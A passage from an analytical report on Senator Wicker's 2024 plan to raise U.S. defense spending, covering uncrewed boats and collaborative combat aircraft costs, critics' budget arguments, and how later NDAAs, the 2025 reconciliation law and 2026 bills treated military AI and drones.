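The Black Sea comparison is weaker when it comes to distance. Ukraine launches its boats from its own coast, while American boats would have to be near Taiwan before the fighting started or get there during it. The Belfer Center says commanders need detailed plans for this, and its analysis assumes that the United States would have enough warning. Wicker suggests converting existing vessels into motherships, but he does not explain how they would survive close to China. Distance may matter more for deterrence than the quality of the AI, since Beijing has little reason to fear drones that cannot arrive in time.

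The programs Wicker stressed most have not delivered uncrewed systems in large numbers. The Navy did not choose companies for sea trials of medium uncrewed boats until May 2026.

### What the uncrewed jets cost

The CCA program has moved faster than the boats, but seven weeks after Wicker published his plan, the Stimson Center's *Current Defense Plans Require Unsustainable Future Spending* (2024) reported that the program's costs had already risen nearly 40 percent. It cited an Inside Defense article about a Pentagon request for more CCA money and did not say which costs had grown. If they were development costs, the price of each jet could have stayed the same.

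The Air Force says the price is on target. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter programs, said in June 2026 that each jet would cost about a third as much as an F-35. Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026) puts this at under $30 million. But the Air Force has not disclosed the program's cost or how many jets each company will build, so outsiders cannot check the price. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) estimates $4.5 billion for the first 150 jets, but it uses the Air Force's original target price, so it does not confirm that price.

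The schedule is better evidence of progress. The Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril in June 2026, a little over two years after choosing them to build prototypes. That was four months early, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. For comparison, congressional auditors found that major Pentagon programs now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly describes that figure as a delay. But CCA has not yet delivered a combat-ready force, and a General Atomics prototype crashed in 2026, which led to a month-long grounding.

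The Air Force has expanded its plans for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) anyway. It first planned to have more than 100 delivered or on order by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*. By September 2026, it wanted at least 500 by 2032, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032 Now In USAF's Plans*. That month it took delivery of an FQ-42, the General Atomics jet, according to Singsit (2026) in *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*. General Atomics has since brought in a Boeing subsidiary to help build more, Trevithick (2026) wrote in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*.

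At the target price, 500 jets would cost up to $15 billion to buy. Stimson's rule of thumb is that owning a weapon costs about twice as much as buying it, which would add $30 billion over the jets' lifetimes. The Pentagon could afford that with defense spending well below 5 percent of GDP, but it would have to buy the jets faster. The nearly $1 billion the Air Force requested for purchases in fiscal 2027 would cover about three dozen jets. To reach 500 by 2032, it would have to buy more than twice that many every year afterward.

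The software is further behind than the aircraft. The Air Force buys it separately, under common technical standards, so it can put a different company's program on the same jet. It will pay the full license fee only if the software meets the needs of the people who fly with it. Anduril, one of the three companies still competing to be the main supplier, said it had found basic problems in its first approach and completely rebuilt its system. The Air Force plans to choose the winner by summer 2027, the year Wicker expects the Navy to be at its smallest.

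## How analysts and legislators responded, and what Congress enacted

Most of the debate over Wicker's plan was about whether the country needs to spend 5 percent of GDP on defense and how it would pay. Hardly anyone discussed the plan's AI content, which is unsurprising because there was so little of it. Clark brought up uncrewed systems, the Stimson Center criticized the cost of CCA jets, and one article attacked AI weapons as part of American strategy in general.

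### Support for more money, if not for 5 percent

Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican on the Armed Services Committee, told the Washington Examiner that Biden's defense request was "grossly inadequate" and that Wicker was right that munitions, nuclear forces and space needed sustained investment. But she did not mention the 5 percent target, and the newspaper found that none of Wicker's Republican colleagues on the committee had specifically endorsed it.

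Wicker got stronger support in July 2024 from the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, a bipartisan panel that Congress set up to review the Pentagon's strategy. Jane Harman, a former Democratic congresswoman, chaired it. The commission agreed with much of his diagnosis. It found that the United States faced its most serious threats since 1945 and that the 2022 strategy had not adequately planned for adversaries acting together. It wanted American forces that could lead coalitions to defeat both China and Russia while deterring others. It also called for a national effort on the scale of the Cold War. Wicker said that goal "matches my plan", according to his office's *Senator Wicker in Armed Services Hearing*.

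Wicker's plan matches the commission's recommendations less closely than he suggested. Kosiak (2025), in *The Fiscal Implications of a Major Increase in U.S. Military Spending*, calculates that the commission's wording could imply defense spending of more than 7 percent of GDP, based on the average from 1946 to 1979. But the commission's immediate request was only for 3 to 5 percent growth after inflation for one year. Even if Congress repeated the 5 percent increase every year while the economy grew by 2 percent, defense spending would take about 17 years to rise from 3 to 5 percent of GDP, compared with the five to seven years Wicker wants.

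The commission also accepted that taxes would have to rise. It noted that the United States had paid for its Cold War forces partly with top income tax rates above 70 percent and corporate rates averaging 50 percent. This makes its case more credible than that of Wicker, who praised the commission's report at the hearing but did not mention taxes.

### Whether the country could afford it

Some of the most damaging criticism came from people who wanted a bigger defense budget. Wicker's plan cites Brian Riedl, a budget expert at the conservative Manhattan Institute. Riedl told the Washington Examiner that the military was falling behind China and called the situation "dire", but he said the proposal was "just not remotely realistic". He put its cost at $5 trillion over a decade, on top of $4 trillion to extend the 2017 tax cuts and $20 trillion in debt the government already expected to add.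 He expected the yearly deficit to reach $4 trillion to $5 trillion within ten years.

Riedl also objected to starting from a spending target and then looking for things to buy. In past peacetime buildups, he said, budgets grew faster than the Pentagon's ability to spend the money well. Clark, who was less critical, favored between 3 and 5 percent. He called 5 percent "aspirational" and doubted that it was necessary. He worried most that interest on the debt, already about as large as the defense budget, would leave less money for defense.

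Kosiak, who handled defense budgets in the Obama White House, made the most detailed estimate in a paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a smaller American military role abroad. He calculates that reaching 5 percent of GDP would raise yearly defense spending by 88 percent after inflation, to about $1.7 trillion in 2034. Without new taxes or cuts elsewhere, federal debt would reach about 260 percent of GDP by 2054, up from a projected 166 percent under existing policies. A major tax cut could bring it to 310 percent.

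These debt figures assume that the higher spending lasts for three decades, which Wicker did not propose. By Kosiak's numbers, the buildup would add about 2.2 percent of GDP to each year's deficit. If Congress kept it up for ten years and then reversed it, the extra debt would be roughly 22 percent of GDP before interest, far less than the 94 percentage points in his projection.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the increase would be temporary. Kosiak doubts it, because military buildups create pressure to keep spending and China would probably respond by building up too. He says it is hard to take the promise seriously without a date for reversing the increase and a level to return to. Wicker has given neither, so Kosiak's assumption that the increase would last seems a fair warning, even if it doesn't describe the plan.

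*Spending 5% of GDP on military now would be absolutely nuts*, an article in the Quincy Institute's online magazine Responsible Statecraft, compares the target to a "military tax" that would take five cents of every extra dollar the economy produces, whatever the threat. It also warns of an arms race with China, which spends around 2 percent of its GDP on its military and so could spend more. The article treats 5 percent as a permanent floor, which goes further than Wicker did, but its objection to tying defense spending to GDP applies for as long as the target lasts.

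Justin Logan of the libertarian Cato Institute told the Washington Examiner that lawmakers might be tempted to cut the defense budget because they would not cut Social Security, Medicare or Medicaid. So far, Congress has instead increased defense spending and borrowed more.

### Whether more money would buy a bigger force

Other critics thought the money would do little good even if the country could afford it. In a July 2024 paper for the Stimson Center, Dan Grazier, Julia Gledhill and Geoff Wilson point out that defense spending had grown by more than 48 percent after inflation since 2000, while the Air Force's combat fleet shrank from 2,688 aircraft to 1,473. They blame failed weapons programs. The Navy, for example, planned 32 Zumwalt-class destroyers but built only three, after costs rose sharply and the ammunition for the ship's special gun approached $1 million a round.

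This is a serious problem for Wicker's account of the "death spiral", which he attributes mainly to the Pentagon buying too little. He could reply that much of the added money went to wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and to rising pay and benefits, but that would not explain the Zumwalt. The Stimson paper also points out a problem with the Reagan precedent. In 1983 the Pentagon analyst Chuck Spinney warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that the buildup was creating a "bow wave" of future costs, because contractors routinely underestimated what new weapons would cost.

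In *Unlimited National Security Spending Doesn't Make Us Safer*, Gledhill argues that bigger budgets let officials avoid choosing between weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *Who gives 'Three Cheers for the Military-Industrial Complex'?* disputes that the military had been neglected, since the Pentagon received well over $6 trillion in a decade. It blames an overambitious strategy of preparing to fight almost anywhere, which it says includes a surge of investment in pilotless weapons that use AI and need little or no human input. This was the closest any of these critics came to discussing military AI, and the article did not connect it to Wicker's proposals.

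Contractors may also keep much of the new money. Stimson Center's *The Ugly Truth about the Permanent War Economy* cites a 2023 Pentagon study which found that contractors' cash payments to shareholders rose 73 percent from the 2000s to the 2010s, while they significantly reduced their own investment in factories and research. Wicker's committee has since accepted part of this criticism. Its 2026 defense bill would ban stock buybacks and dividends by defense contractors unless they submit a plan for investing in research, facilities and workers, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The industry's trade group says the restriction would discourage the investment the committee wants.

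### The $25 billion amendment

Wicker had his first chance to get some of the money two weeks after he published the plan, when the committee wrote its version of the fiscal 2025 NDAA. He proposed an amendment adding about $25 billion, less than half of the $55 billion he had asked for, and called it a "down payment". Breaking Defense's *SASC breaks spending cap by $25 billion in FY25 defense policy bill* reports that three Democrats helped him pass it. Wicker had argued that the appropriators would probably agree to the increase without cutting domestic programs.

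The committee then approved the whole bill by 22 votes to 3. Jack Reed, the committee's Democratic chairman, voted no, as did the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Tom Cotton. In a joint statement published by Senator Roger Wicker's office, *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), Reed praised the bill's support for AI and counter-drone defenses. He agreed that defense needed more money but would not back an increase that appropriators could not provide without breaking the spending caps.

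Several of the bill's smaller provisions closely resembled Wicker's list. The committee added $500 million for counter-drone technology, compared with the $585 million he had proposed under several headings. It also increased funding for the Marines' low-profile resupply boat, required a competition between extra-large underwater vehicles and blocked the retirement of F-22s and F-15Es. As the committee's senior Republican, Wicker probably influenced these provisions, but he didn't originate every item. Air Force Times found that some of his list mirrored the "unfunded priorities" that the services and regional commands send to Congress each year.

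The appropriators were less accommodating than Wicker had suggested. The leaders of the Senate's defense appropriations panel, Democrat Jon Tester and Republican Susan Collins, wanted to exceed the cap. But Patty Murray, the Democrat who chaired the full Appropriations Committee, insisted that domestic spending also grow if defense spending did, which Republicans had historically opposed.

The final fiscal 2025 NDAA, which Biden signed in December 2024, left out the $25 billion and authorized about $895 billion, in line with the cap. Congress then failed to pass a regular defense appropriations bill. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, fiscal 2025 was the first year that the military spent entirely under a continuing resolution. Wicker blames such stopgap laws for keeping new technology out of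 production.

### Acquisition reform and the 2025 reconciliation law

Wicker had more success after Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025 and he became the committee's chairman. In December 2024 he had published *Restoring Freedom's Forge*, a paper on how the Pentagon buys weapons, and introduced the FoRGED Act to carry it out. He wanted to repeal outdated rules, make commercial products the default choice and put related programs under one executive who could shift effort to those that were working. These proposals addressed the "valleys of death" more directly than anything in the May plan.

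Congress included much of the FoRGED Act, along with a similar House proposal, the SPEED Act, in the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, calls the two proposals "transformational" but reports that lawmakers worry the Pentagon is not using the flexibility they have given it. The fiscal 2026 law, which Trump signed in December 2025, authorized about $901 billion, not much more than the year before. It also required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, a subject Wicker had not raised in his plan.

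The large increase came through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending and tax changes by simple majority. Wicker had asked for $120 billion over two years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, whose defense section he helped write, provided $155 billion, according to Kosiak in *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Request*. The law also extended the 2017 tax cuts, combining higher defense spending with tax cuts as Kosiak and Riedl had warned about.

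The law's AI and uncrewed items are far larger than those in Wicker's 2024 list:

| Purpose | Wicker's 2024 list | 2025 reconciliation law |
|---|---|---|
| Small and medium uncrewed boats | $200 million | $3.6 billion |
| Uncrewed underwater vehicles | $240 million | $1.3 billion |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | $150 million | $678 million |
| Items labeled as AI | $14.5 million | At least $395 million |

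The AI figure for the law combines $250 million to expand Cyber Command's AI work with $145 million to develop AI for one-way attack drones and naval systems. The comparison is inexact because Wicker's list covered one year, while the Pentagon has until September 2029 to commit the law's money. But AI's share also grew, from 0.03 percent of Wicker's list to about 0.25 percent of the $155 billion.

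The law carries out Wicker's plan most clearly on the boats, because it funded their production and not just experiments. Its AI items are harder to trace to the plan, whose two AI pilot programs did not involve cyber operations or attack drones.

### The $1.5 trillion request

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, with $1.15 trillion to come through the normal yearly process and $350 billion through another reconciliation bill. Kosiak calculates that this would be a one-year increase of 40 percent after inflation, not counting another $200 billion the administration planned to request for its war with Iran.

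The $1.5 trillion request is the closest any budget request has come to Wicker's target. It would equal about 4.5 percent of GDP, based on the Senate Appropriations Committee's estimate that its own $1.07 trillion defense bill equals 3.22 percent, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. But the request was Trump's, and it would reach that level much faster than Wicker's plan, which allowed five to seven years. The administration projected that the Pentagon's budget would fall to $1.3 trillion in 2028, so, like Wicker, it presented part of the increase as temporary. Kosiak does not expect that drop to happen, just as he did not expect the one in Wicker's plan.

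The appropriators did not like the reliance on reconciliation either. They argued that "one-time infusions of cash" would not fix munitions production or speed up the purchase of new technology, which need steady yearly increases. Their bill moved into the regular budget nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. This seems right for drones in particular, since a small company has little reason to build a factory for an order that may not recur.

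By November, the $350 billion was in doubt. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said it was an "open question" whether his party had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*, 2026). Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense appropriations panel, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and expected a final total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). If he is right, defense will get about 3 percent of GDP, roughly the level Wicker criticized in 2024.

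### AI in the 2026 Senate bill

Wicker's committee gave AI much more attention in its fiscal 2027 NDAA than he had in the plan. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the bill would write the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons into law, with standards for human judgment and testing, a list of prohibited uses and a central place to report incidents. The Pentagon would also have to develop security standards for AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks with some independence, while building a system to deploy them widely. Another provision would require a study of whether relying on AI erodes the skills troops need in war.

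These provisions cover the safety and human-control questions that the plan left out. Wicker endorsed them as chairman in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, praising the bill's "thoughtful approaches on artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons" and cheap munitions. His support in 2026 doesn't show what he had in mind two years earlier.

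The committee also added more than $1 billion for uncrewed boats and submarines, over twice the $440 million in Wicker's list. This comparison is fairer than the one with the reconciliation law because both figures are additions to an administration's request. The summary does not break the money down by vessel.

The bill's most ambitious proposal for drones is a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command under a four-star officer. Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) reports that Ukraine's separate drone service partly inspired the idea. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense that warfare was changing so fast that some centralization was needed. However, the committee's summary describes the bill as permitting the command rather than requiring it. Wicker's plan had no such command and left uncrewed systems to the individual services.

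The bill has met more opposition than its predecessors. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, compared with 26 to 1 the year before. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said he could not support it unless the war in Iran ended or Congress authorized it, and he objected to clearing the way for more than $1.5 trillion in Pentagon funding. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked the bill over the war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no compromise text, so the new rules for autonomous weapons and AI agents are apparently still proposals.
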